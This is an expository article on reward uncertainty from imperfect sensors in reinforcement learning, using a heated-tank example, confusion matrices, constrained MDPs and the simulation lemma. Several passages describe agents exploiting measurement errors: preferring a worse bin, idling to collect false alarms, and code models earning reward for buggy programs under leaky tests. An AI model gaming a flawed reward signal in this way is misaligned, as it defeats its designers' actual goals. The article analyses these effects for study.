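# Reward uncertainty from imperfect sensors in reinforcement learning: how it differs from model uncertainty and what it means for safe control

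## Rewards, models, sensors and safety limits in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. Over many steps it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. Researchers have applied the method to games, robots, power systems and medical treatment, and AI developers now use it to fine-tune large language models.

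Much of the theory assumes that the reward is known. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) assumes throughout that the learner knows the reward function exactly and in advance, though it adds that one can often relax the assumption. In practice, an instrument measures something, or a program scores something, and the agent trains on the result. If the instrument is noisy or reads high, the number the agent receives (the *observed reward*, or *reading*) differs from the number the designers want maximised (the *true reward*). *Reward-sensing uncertainty* is uncertainty about the true reward that arises because one can only read it through an imperfect sensor.

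Reward uncertainty from imperfect sensors differs from the better-known problem of *model uncertainty*, which means not knowing how the environment moves from one state to the next. The two are easy to confuse, but the basic definitions already show that errors in the sensor readings behave differently from errors in the dynamics.

### The Markov decision process

The standard description of a reinforcement learning problem is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has five ingredients:

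- a set of *states* $S$, the situations the agent can be in (the position of a self-driving car, say, or the health of a patient);
- a set of *actions* $A$;
- *transition probabilities* $P(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that the next state is $s'$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. These are the environment's *dynamics*;
- a *reward* $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$;
- a *discount factor* $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, which makes a reward $t$ steps in the future count for only $\gamma^t$ of its face value.

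"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$ keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and sets how far ahead the agent looks. The usual measure of that distance is the effective horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward's weight halves with about every 69 steps of delay.

A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions: $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *value* of a policy is the total discounted reward it earns on average,

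$$V^\pi = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where the average runs over the starting state, the policy's own random choices and the randomness in the dynamics. The agent's task is to find a policy with the highest value.

One more object will do a lot of work later. The *occupancy measure* of a policy records how often the policy visits each state and action, with later visits discounted:

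$$d^\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a).$$

Value is then simply occupancy multiplied by reward and added up, which takes one line to show:

$$V^\pi = \sum_{t} \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} \Pr(s_t = s,\, a_t = a)\, r(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

The identity is old and well known. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) includes a proof and also explains how to recover a policy from its occupancy measure. Dividing the occupancy of a state and action by the total occupancy of that state gives the policy's probability of taking that action there. Choosing a policy is therefore equivalent to choosing an occupancy measure.

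The identity is useful here because it separates errors about the dynamics from errors about the reward. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that the starting distribution, the policy, the dynamics and the discount factor together determine the occupancy measure. The occupancy measure therefore doesn't depend on the reward once the policy is fixed. A mistake about the dynamics then puts the wrong $d^\pi$ into the sum, while a mistake about the reward puts in the wrong $r$.

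Chen and colleagues, like some others, use "model" to mean both the transition probabilities and the reward function. Here it means only the dynamics, because the broader usage would obscure the distinction just drawn.

### Adding a safety cost and a budget

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps harm separate from reward, so the designer doesn't have to guess how large a penalty to subtract from the reward. It adds a second signal, the *safety cost* $c(s,a)$, which measures harm or closeness to harm, and a budget $B$ for how much of it the policy may accumulate on average. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) traces the framework to work by Eitan Altman in 1999. The constraint can also cover things other than physical danger, and Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2023) mention limits on average power in wireless sensor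 networks and on the growth of queues.

In terms of occupancy the whole problem fits on three lines:

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\ \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, r(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{s,a} d(s,a)\, c(s,a) \le B,$$

$$\sum_a d(s,a) = \rho(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} P(s \mid s',a')\, d(s',a') \quad \text{for every state } s.$$

Here $\rho(s)$ is the probability of starting in state $s$. The last line ensures that the agent can be in a state only if it started there or transitioned into it. The dynamics appear only in this line, the reward only in the first, and the safety cost only in the second. Every line is linear in $d$, so standard linear-programming software can solve the problem if it is small and $P$, $r$ and $c$ are known. The best policy may have to randomise between actions to use up the budget exactly.

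Larger problems need approximate methods. A common approach, which Kushwaha and colleagues describe at length, trains the agent on $r - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the safety cost and $\lambda$ is its weight. The algorithm raises $\lambda$ while the policy's safety cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below the limit.

(Readers who compare sources will run into two conventions. Chen and colleagues multiply the occupancy measure by $1-\gamma$ so that it sums to one, in which case the value formula needs a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in front. Kushwaha and colleagues define occupancy the same way but leave the factor out. For ranking policies by reward this is harmless, since it rescales every policy alike. For the budget it isn't: with $\gamma = 0.99$, the constraint in their linear program is a hundred times looser than the one they set out to impose. The unscaled definition above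 avoids the issue.)

A budget on average cost also does not rule out individual unsafe actions. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy can take them while staying within its budget in expectation, and adds a check at every step. A runtime mechanism compares the cost of the proposed action with a threshold based partly on the remaining budget and time, and replaces the action if the cost is too high.

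Even that is too lenient for some hazards. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of torque limits on a robot arm, where going over the limit once can wreck the hardware, so the constraint has to hold at every step. A CMDP can express such a limit with a cost of 1 whenever the system is over the limit and 0 otherwise, and a budget of zero. Since costs can't be negative, the average total can be zero only if the probability of ever going over the limit is zero.

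Nothing described so far distinguishes the actual cost from a sensor's reading of it. A controller that has only the readings must leave a safety margin below the limit. How large that margin should be is discussed later.

### Noise, bias and two kinds of uncertainty

Measurement error comes in two kinds. *Sensor noise* is random and averages to zero over repeated readings. If the errors are independent, averaging $n$ readings divides the spread by $\sqrt{n}$, so a hundred readings cut the noise to a tenth. *Sensor bias* is the error that remains no matter how many readings are averaged, such as the error from a ruler missing its first millimetre. JCGM's *VIM definitions with informative annotations*, the official vocabulary of metrology, has separate entries for random and systematic error.

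Statisticians also distinguish *aleatoric* uncertainty, which comes from randomness and which more data does not remove, from *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from ignorance and which suitable data can remove. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, describes aleatoric uncertainty as the uncertainty that would remain for someone who knew the true probabilities. Noise is therefore aleatoric, while an unknown bias is epistemic because someone who knew the bias would subtract it.

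Dynamics and sensors can each involve both epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, writes the next state as $f^*(x_t, a_t) + w_t$, where $f^*$ is a fixed function that the agent doesn't know and $w_t$ is a random disturbance. More data helps the agent learn $f^*$, but doesn't help it predict the next $w_t$. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate aleatoric uncertainty with a very noisy sensor and epistemic uncertainty with the unknown dynamics of a state that the agent has never explored. Both examples are fine, but they could suggest that the type of uncertainty depends on whether it comes from the sensors or the dynamics. It doesn't, since a sensor can also have an unknown bias, which is epistemic.

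The word "suitable" in the definition of epistemic uncertainty also matters. Many authors drop it and say that epistemic uncertainty is the part that shrinks as data accumulates. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, uses a small example to prove that this definition contradicts the field's standard way of measuring epistemic uncertainty. Somebody has flipped a fair coin and hidden the result. All the training data comes from one place, where the labels are further, unrelated coin flips. The predictor has to predict the label at a second place, where the label is the hidden result. A million observations from the first place leave its uncertainty about that label unchanged, while one observation from the second place would remove it.

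Young concludes that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on how one collects the data. More of the same data can reduce some epistemic uncertainty, but some requires data from a different source. In intermediate cases, a small fraction $\eta$ of the samples comes from the informative source, and the number of samples needed grows like $1/\eta$.

Young is writing about predictive models, but the description also fits a constant bias in an instrument well. Suppose a thermometer sits in a liquid whose temperature isn't independently known. The readings would be the same whether the liquid were one degree hotter or the thermometer read one degree high, so repeating them won't distinguish the two. Taking readings at a known temperature will reveal the bias, at least once the noise has averaged out.

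Researchers disagree about whether the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" are worth keeping. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that researchers have given them so many meanings that they now confuse more than they clarify. *Position* (2025) gives the example of error that arises when a type of model is too simple for its data. One school of thought counts this error as aleatoric because it persists even with infinite data, while another says it can't be aleatoric because a better type of model would remove it. For a sensor, one can mostly avoid this disagreement by saying which measurement, if any, would make the error smaller.

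### The running example: a heated tank

A tank of liquid has an electric heater and a single thermometer. At each step the agent sets the heater power $u$, in kilowatts, and the tank settles at a temperature of

$$T = 20 + g\,u \quad \text{°C}.$$

The tank's *gain*, $g$, is the number of degrees that each kilowatt adds. The designers think it lies between 1.8 and 2.2. They want the liquid hot, so the true reward for each step is $0.1 \times (T - 60)$. They also need the temperature to stay below 80 °C at every step.

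Nobody observes $T$ itself. The thermometer gives

$$y = T + b + \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with a standard deviation of 2 °C, fresh at every reading, and $b$ is a constant bias. The designers don't know $b$ either, only that it is at most 1 °C in either direction. The agent therefore trains on the observed reward $0.1 \times (y - 60)$. The safety signal is the same reading $y$, which the controller compares with 80. One instrument does both jobs, so a single error reaches both the reward and the safety check.

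As an MDP this is about as simple as they come. The state is the temperature, the action is the heater power, and the safety cost is 1 whenever $T$ is 80 °C or more. Because the tank settles within a step, the temperature depends only on the power the agent has just chosen. The dynamics contain no randomness, so all the uncertainty about the tank sits in $g$. (Strictly, an agent that sees its state only through an imperfect instrument faces a *partially observable* MDP, which is harder in general. The complication does little harm here, since the power alone fixes the temperature.)

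The reward keeps increasing above 80 °C, so an agent guided only by the reward would run the heater as high as it could. With the limit in force, the best temperatures are just below it.

| Quantity | In the example | A fact about |
|---|---|---|
| Gain $g$ | Unknown, between 1.8 and 2.2 °C per kilowatt | The tank |
| Settling temperature $T$ | $20 + g\,u$ | The tank, at the chosen power |
| Noise $\varepsilon$ | Standard deviation 2 °C | The thermometer |
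| Bias $b$ | Unknown, at most 1 °C either way | The thermometer |
| Reading $y$ | $T + b + \varepsilon$ | Both at once |

We can check the table by considering two changes to the system. Replacing the thermometer changes the bias and perhaps the noise, but each kilowatt still heats the liquid as much as before. If the tank is insulated instead, $g$ changes and the thermometer's errors stay the same. The reward formula and the 80 °C limit are the designers' choices, not properties of the thermometer or the tank. Both refer to the liquid's actual temperature, whatever the thermometer reads.

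## What it means for a reward to be uncertain because it is measured

A measured reward has three parts: a true reward, a reading, and a probability law that links them. The agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and earns a true reward $r$, which it doesn't observe. It receives a reading $\tilde r$ instead, at random, according to

$$C(\tilde r \mid r, s, a),$$

the probability of the reading $\tilde r$ when the true reward is $r$. The law $C$ describes the sensor, and a perfect sensor would put all the probability on $\tilde r = r$. Reward-sensing uncertainty is whatever the designers still don't know about the true reward once they have the readings. They may know $C$ exactly and still be unable to work back from a reading to the true reward, because the sensor is noisy. They may also not know $C$. In the tank both happen at once, since the thermometer is noisy and the designers don't know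 its bias.

Wang, Liu and Li (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, set up the problem in nearly the same way. They allow the law to depend on the state, but mostly study the simpler case where it depends only on the true reward. If the reward can take only a few values, $C$ is a table called the *reward confusion matrix*. The entry in row $j$ and column $k$ is the probability that a true reward of $R_j$ produces a reading of $R_k$.

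Even when a sensor's error rates are known, a single reading can leave a lot of doubt. Suppose a robot drops parts into a bin, and a camera reports 1 for a correct placement and 0 otherwise. The camera misses 20% of correct placements and gives a false alarm on 10% of the others. If the robot is still learning and succeeds once in ten tries, then in a thousand tries the camera reports 1 for 80 of the 100 successes and 90 of the 900 failures. Only 80 of the 170 reported successes, or 47%, are real. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) builds this calculation into the agent, which uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability that each detected event happened.

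Temperatures and speeds vary continuously, so a table doesn't fit them directly. Wang and colleagues divide the range of rewards into intervals and treat each interval as one value. Narrower intervals are more accurate but require estimating a larger table. In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) instead use a table of the probabilities that the reading is a given whole number of intervals above or below the true reward. With intervals of 0.2, a true reward of 1.95 shifted down by one interval reads 1.75. They prove that such a table can approximate any continuous error to within the width of one interval, provided the readings stay inside the range of possible rewards.

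### The forms that error takes

The simplest forms are the zero-mean noise and constant bias described earlier. Electrical noise in the tank's thermometer scatters the observed reward by about 0.2 around its average. A kitchen scale not zeroed with the bowl on it has a constant bias equal to the bowl's weight.

Errors can also depend on the state. Suppose the robot can use either of two bins, and one stands by a window. Glare makes the camera miss many correct placements there, while in the shade it misses few. (If the error may depend on the state in any way at all, the problem is a *corrupt reward MDP*, which comes up later.)

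An instrument *saturates* when the quantity it measures goes past the end of its scale. Ignoring noise, if the tank's thermometer stopped at 75 °C, it would read 75 whether the liquid was at 76 or 79. The observed reward would be 1.5 in both cases, although the true rewards would be 1.6 and 1.9, so the agent would have no reason to prefer the hotter setting. The safety check would also be unable to detect that the liquid had reached 80 °C, because the reading could not go above 75.

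*Drift* is a bias that changes with time, as when a probe ages. It can mislead a learning agent because the agent tries different settings at different times. Suppose a thermometer drifts upwards by 0.1 °C a day, and the agent tries a setting that gives 75 °C on the first day and one that gives 73 °C thirty days later. The second setting reads 76 °C, so it looks better. Wang and colleagues tested a mild form of drift on a toy problem by changing the miss and false-alarm rates three times over 70,000 steps. Their method, which estimated the rates from recent readings only, adjusted after each change.

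Finally, readings can be missing, for example when a wireless link drops out. If the software fills the gap with a zero, a dropout during a success counts as another miss. If it skips the step, the remaining readings still give the right average as long as the dropouts are unrelated to the reward. But suppose a delivery robot completes six deliveries out of ten and falls over on the other four, breaking its transmitter in three of the falls. The log contains seven attempts, six of them successful, so the success rate appears to be 86% instead of 60%.

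Wang and colleagues sort errors by cause instead. *Inherent* noise comes from physical conditions, such as the temperature and lighting around a robot's sensors. *Application-specific* noise comes from the task. In their example, an agent learns from human feedback, which varies greatly between instructors. *Adversarial* noise comes from deliberate interference, such as making a sensor report the reverse of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) similarly lists measurement artefacts, imperfect annotators and automated checkers as causes.

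Different causes can produce exactly the same $C$, such as glare at one bin and a saboteur who smears the lens there. But the saboteur may notice the designers correcting for the smear and change tactics, while glare doesn't respond to the correction. A method that learns $C$ from past readings is therefore more reliable against inherent noise than against an adversary.

### Random rewards, hidden states and wrong objectives

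A reward can be random even when the sensor is perfect. Suppose a laboratory rig has levers that release pellets, and the true reward is the number of pellets. Lever A releases a pellet on every pull, but its counter misses one in five. Lever B releases a pellet on four pulls out of five, and its counter is perfect. Both levers give a reading of 1 on 80% of pulls. Lever B's randomness is in the true reward, which is what the designers care about, while lever A's is only in the counter.

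This matters when a third lever actually pays out nine times in ten and has a perfect counter. That lever is better than lever B but worse than lever A, even though A's readings look just like B's. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that random true rewards can produce the same readings as fixed true rewards measured by a noisy sensor. They therefore estimate the confusion matrix only for problems where each state and action has one fixed true reward.

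Reward-sensing uncertainty is different from having a hidden state. In a partially observable MDP, the agent observes its state imperfectly but may still receive accurate reward readings, like a robot in fog with an exact score counter. If the score counter is faulty, the robot has reward-sensing uncertainty even in clear air.

*Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (2025) translates the second problem into the first by treating the true reward as a hidden part of the next state, for an agent that decides at each step whether to take a measurement. It also explains why the two problems remain different in practice. As the agent's estimate of an average reward becomes more accurate, the agent has less reason to measure, and its probability of measuring falls to zero. Knowing where the robot was in the fog a minute ago is much less useful than having past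 measurements of an average reward, because the robot has moved.

Some problems have features of both. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* studies *reward machines*, which are programs that give reward according to which events have happened and in what order (fetch the key, then open the door). If a sensor wrongly detects the key, the agent is wrong about both its progress and the reward it should expect.

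Measurement error is also different from a badly chosen objective that is measured accurately. Suppose the tank's designers ask for hot liquid because they want a powder to dissolve, but the powder spoils above 70 °C. A perfect thermometer wouldn't help them. If the agent would still learn the wrong thing with a flawless instrument of the same kind, the problem is the objective.

The test isn't fully conclusive, because its result depends on what one calls the true reward. If the true reward is the amount of dissolved powder, one could describe the thermometer as a very poor powder sensor whose error depends on the state. This ambiguity doesn't arise for the tank, because the true reward there is defined as a function of the liquid's temperature, but it arises constantly for a program that grades answers.

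### When sensor error changes the best policy

An agent that maximises average total reward, and has plenty of data, responds to sensor error only through the *average* reading. Write $m(s,a)$ for the average reading when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The occupancy identity from the previous section then gives the value that the agent is really maximising:

$$\tilde V^\pi = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\, m(s,a).$$

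Zero-mean noise slows learning but doesn't change which policy is best, because it leaves the mean measured reward $m$ equal to the true reward $r$. Other sensor errors matter only if policies rank differently under $m$ than under $r$.

Take rewards of 0 and 1. Let $e_+$ be the miss rate, the probability that a true 1 reads as 0, and let $e_-$ be the false-alarm rate, the probability that a true 0 reads as 1. When $r = 1$ the average reading is $1 - e_+$, and when $r = 0$ it is $e_-$. Both cases fit on one line:

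$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r] = (1 - e_+)\,r + e_-\,(1 - r) = (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,r + e_-.$$

Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, prove the same formula for programs that grade a language model's answers. If the rates are the same in every state, putting the formula into the sum gives

$$\tilde V^\pi = (1 - e_+ - e_-)\,V^\pi + \frac{e_-}{1-\gamma},$$

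because the discounted visits of any policy in a task that never ends add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. (For an undiscounted task of fixed length $H$, the last term is $H e_-$.) The added term is the same for every policy, and the factor in front only stretches or shrinks the differences. With $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$, for example, true success rates of 0.8 and 0.6 read as 0.66 and 0.52.

The ranking therefore stays the same if the error rates are the same everywhere, they sum to less than one, and either all episodes have the same length or none ever ends. If the rates sum to one, the readings carry no information, and if they sum to more than one, the ranking reverses.

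Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, tested the condition on the sum of the rates. They trained a small language model to write Python programs and deliberately corrupted the pass-or-fail grades. Writing $J$ for $1 - e_+ - e_-$, they found that accuracy on programming problems outside the training set rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative. In their mathematical model of the training, noise with a positive $J$ only slows learning, though sometimes substantially, and accuracy on a given problem approaches 100% as long as the language model sometimes solves it at the start. If the grader never misses a correct answer, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to $1/t^2$, where $t$ is training time, but with any misses it falls only as $1/t$.

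*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), which studies a similar training method but lets the corruption depend on the question, concludes more pessimistically that the noise weakens the learning signal and that training settles at a worse point. A weaker signal could have this effect because many training schemes, including the one that Cai and colleagues study, also penalise the model for straying from a reference policy. Halving the scale of the reward doubles the relative weight of that penalty, so the model stops closer to the reference. It likewise doubles the relative weight of the safety cost for an agent that maximises $r - \lambda c$ with a fixed $\lambda$. The factor $1 - e_+ - e_-$ is harmless only when the agent isn't trading reward off against something else.

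With more than two reward values, having the same error rates in every state is no longer enough to preserve the best policy. Plotted against the true rewards, the average readings for two values always lie on a straight line, but those for three may not. Suppose a careful policy always earns 1, while a bold one earns 2 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The bold policy is better, with an average of 1.2. If the sensor saturates at 1, however, the bold policy's average reading is 0.6 and the careful policy's is still 1, so the careful policy is wrongly ranked first. This happens even though the sensor works the same way in every state and never gives a larger reward a lower reading than a smaller one. Chen, Zhu and Perrault accordingly give a positive *affine* relation, $m = \omega_0 r + \omega_1$ with $\omega_0 > 0$, as an example of an error that leaves the best policy unchanged.

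There is also an exact answer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study how to infer rewards from behaviour, and for that they need to know when two reward functions rank all policies alike. In an MDP with finitely many states, all of them reachable, this happens exactly when one can get from one reward function to the other by combining three changes:

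- multiplying every reward by the same positive number;
- *potential shaping*, which attaches a number $\Phi(s)$ to each state and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$;
- moving reward between the possible next states while keeping the average for each state and action the same.

Potential shaping works because the reward added when the agent enters a state is subtracted when it leaves. Over a whole run, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends on the starting state and not on the policy. A constant bias $b$ is the special case in which $\Phi$ equals $-b/(1-\gamma)$ everywhere, so the tank's thermometer can read a degree high, adding 0.1 to every observed reward, without changing which heater setting looks best.

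Any error in the average readings outside this list changes the ranking of at least two policies. These may all be poor policies, in which case the best one still ranks first. The size of the error doesn't reliably indicate how much the ranking changes. Skalse and Abate point out that two reward functions can be arbitrarily close numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders. If two heater settings differ in true reward by a thousandth, an error of two thousandths in favor of the worse one is enough to swap them.

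### Two ways for the ranking to fail

The two bins show what happens when error rates differ by place. At the bin by the window the robot succeeds on 80% of tries, and the camera has a miss rate of 0.4 and a false-alarm rate of 0.05. At the shaded bin the robot succeeds on 60% of tries, with a miss rate of 0.05 and a false-alarm rate of 0.1. The average readings are

$$\text{window:}\quad (1 - 0.4 - 0.05) \times 0.8 + 0.05 = 0.49,$$

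$$\text{shade:}\quad (1 - 0.05 - 0.1) \times 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.61.$$

An agent trained on these readings learns to use the worse bin, and more data makes it more certain of that choice. It would learn to use the better bin only if the miss rate at the window dropped below 0.25.

At each bin the camera's error rates sum to well under one, so neither bin looks alarming. If the robot uses both bins equally often, the camera misses 25% of all successes and gives a false alarm on about 8% of all failures, and an engineer who checked only these totals would conclude that the ranking was safe. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a related problem in models trained to write code against imperfect tests. The overall effect of wrongly awarded passes stayed within a margin the study had fixed in advance, yet close to half of the wrongly awarded reward went to programs with real bugs, concentrated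 on tasks that could have been predicted. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that when error rates depend on the content of an answer, their formulas correct for an average error rate and leave some bias.

The ranking can also fail when the error rates are identical everywhere, if an episode ends as soon as the agent succeeds. Suppose the camera has $e_+ = 0.2$ and $e_- = 0.1$ at every step, a success is worth 1, and an episode lasts at most 20 steps. A robot that succeeds at step 5 has four steps with a true reward of 0 and one with a true reward of 1. A robot that idles for all 20 steps earns nothing. Without discounting, their average total readings are

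$$\text{finish at step 5:}\quad 4 \times 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.2,$$

$$\text{idle for 20 steps:}\quad 20 \times 0.1 = 2.0.$$

Idling does better because each extra step adds another chance of a false alarm. At these rates, it does better whenever the time limit exceeds 12 steps.

The false alarms act like a small constant bonus for each step of the episode. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes the same effect in a grid world where the agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal. Adding 2 to every reward means that each step earns a point, so the best policy is to avoid the goal. If all episodes had the same length, the addition would not change the best policy.

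Experiments in imitation learning, where an agent learns from demonstrations and a classifier supplies the reward, support this. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) notes that common methods implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends, so the sign of the rewards before the end can matter a great deal. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) tested rewards that were always positive, and in every environment the agents failed the task and continued until the time limit. Rewards that were always negative worked better when completing the task was the only way to end an episode, but when there were other ways, the agents finished sooner and succeeded less often. A sensor that reads too low could similarly lead an agent to end episodes early.

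One remedy from this literature doesn't help with a faulty camera. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) suggests continuing each episode after its end with zero-reward steps. This helps when a program learns the reward from people's comparisons, because the comparisons leave a constant undetermined and the zeros set its value. The robot already gets zero reward after finishing, so adding these steps would leave the totals at 1.2 and 2.0.

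Leaving the camera running until step 20 would help, because the robot that finished early would then collect false alarms for another 15 steps, and its total would rise to 2.7. The designers could also subtract the false-alarm rate from every reading, which turns the totals into 0.7 and 0. Dividing by $1 - e_+ - e_-$ as well gives the true values, 1 and 0, which is the idea behind the *surrogate reward* described later. Both corrections require the designers to know the error rates, but leaving the camera running doesn't.

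## How reward-sensing uncertainty differs from model uncertainty

One could object that the distinction is only verbal, because reward-sensing uncertainty is model uncertainty about the reward function. A Markov decision process (MDP) includes a reward function as well as transition probabilities, so an agent that doesn't know the reward doesn't know the whole model. Many researchers treat rewards as part of the model. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) describes model-based reinforcement learning as estimating both transitions and rewards from data, and work on *parameter uncertainty* in MDPs covers errors in either.

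Although the objection is right about how people use the word "model", the distinction between reward errors and dynamics errors still matters if they have different effects, need different planning methods and leave different evidence.

The objection also conflates not knowing the reward function with knowing it but being unable to measure its inputs. The tank's designers chose the formula $0.1 \times (T - 60)$, so they know the reward function exactly, but they don't know the true reward at any step because they don't know $T$.

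### What "known reward" assumes about the readings

Papers on safe learning often assume that the agent knows the reward and the safety cost. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm that explores an unknown system while keeping its expected safety cost within a budget. The algorithm treats the dynamics as unknown and, "without loss of generality", the reward and cost as known, so it guards only against uncertainty about the dynamics. It collects data on states, actions and next states, and uses them to build a set of plausible dynamics. It accepts a new policy only if, allowing for the worst plausible dynamics, that policy is close enough to one it already counts as safe.

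The phrase "without loss of generality" can reasonably be defended, because an agent that doesn't know the reward function can record each step's reward as an extra coordinate of the next state and learn to predict it like any other coordinate. This works if the recorded value is the true reward, perhaps with zero-mean noise added. If the sensor is biased, the agent learns to predict the sensor's reading instead of the true reward, so the assumption leaves out the sensor's bias.

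The assumption that states are accurate is just as important. The tank's designers know the cost function, but suppose the thermometer reads 1 °C low. When the liquid is at 80.5 °C, the recorded temperature is 79.5 °C, ignoring noise, so the cost function gives 0 instead of the true cost of 1. This can't happen in the setting that As and colleagues study, because their data contain the true states.

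Among theory texts, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) similarly assumes known, deterministic rewards, so any two MDPs it compares have the same rewards. The safe-control-gym benchmark, a suite of simulated control tasks released in 2021, lets users disturb the control inputs, the state measurements and physical properties such as mass, but not the reward.

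The assumption is sensible when a simulator computes the reward from its own exact state, and it lets researchers concentrate on the dynamics, which are often harder to learn. It needs more thought when a physical instrument measures the reward.

### What is unknown

At 28 kW the tank settles at $20 + 28g$ °C. Since $g$ lies between 1.8 and 2.2, the liquid could be from 70.4 to 81.6 °C, and the top of that range is above the limit. If $g$ is 2.2, the liquid is too hot, and a perfect thermometer would read above the limit.

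Now suppose the designers know that $g$ is exactly 2, so that the liquid is at 76 °C. The thermometer's average reading could still be anywhere from 75 to 77 °C, and single readings scatter by about another 2 °C. Neither error changes the liquid's temperature, so the true reward stays at 1.6. If the designers didn't know $g$, the true reward could be anywhere from 1.04 to 2.16.

This comparison holds the heater power fixed. A controller that adjusts the power until the average reading is 79 °C leaves the liquid at $79 - b$, which is anywhere from 78 to 80 °C. The bias then affects the temperature, but only by changing the controller's action. Similarly, the occupancy identity separates the two kinds of error only for a fixed policy.

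### How each error enters the value

If the agent's estimate of the average reward is wrong by $\delta(s,a)$, then by the occupancy identity its estimate of a policy's value is wrong by exactly $\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,\delta(s,a)$. Doubling every reward error doubles the value error, and errors of opposite sign can cancel.

Errors in the dynamics can compound, because each predicted state is the starting point for the next prediction. The tank doesn't show this, since it settles within a step and an error in $g$ doesn't carry over. A slower tank might keep 90% of its excess heat from each step to the next while the heater adds a fixed amount. Its temperature would eventually settle above the surroundings by 10 times the amount added per step. If the tank actually keeps 91%, the multiple is 11.1, and at 92% it is 12.5, so the second percentage point of error raises the multiple by more than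 the first.

The *simulation lemma* bounds both effects. Lobel and Parr trace it to Kearns and Singh's 2002 work on exploration. Take one policy and two MDPs, the true one and the agent's estimate of it, with rewards between 0 and 1. For this policy, let $r(s)$ be the true average reward in state $s$ and $P(s' \mid s)$ the true probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$. Hats mark the agent's estimates. Suppose the estimated reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any state, and the absolute errors in the transition probabilities out of any state sum to at most $\epsilon_P$.

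The value of a state is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s').$$

The same equation holds with hats. Subtracting one from the other, and then adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) V(s')$, gives

$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \big[r(s) - \hat r(s)\big] + \gamma \sum_{s'} \big[P(s' \mid s) - \hat P(s' \mid s)\big] V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s) \big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

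Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The three terms on the right have simple limits:

- The reward term is at most $\epsilon_R$.
- In the middle term, the differences $P - \hat P$ sum to zero, so one can subtract any constant from $V$ without changing the result. Values lie between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, and subtracting the midpoint leaves numbers no larger than $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ in size. The term is therefore at most $\gamma \epsilon_P / (2(1-\gamma))$.
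- The last term is an average of value gaps multiplied by $\gamma$, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$.

Adding these up and solving for $\Delta$ gives the lemma:

$$\Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\, \epsilon_P}{2(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Lobel and Parr state it with the same constants. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) gives a version for a general maximum reward $R_{\max}$, which reduces to this one when $R_{\max} = 1$. The factor of one half depends on rewards starting at 0. If they ran from $-1$ to $1$, the range of values would double and the half would disappear.

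The reward term therefore grows with the horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, and the transition term grows with its square. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and an error of 0.01 in both the rewards and the transitions, the reward term is $0.01/0.01 = 1$ and the transition term is $0.0099/0.0002 = 49.5$. For scale, the highest possible value is 100.

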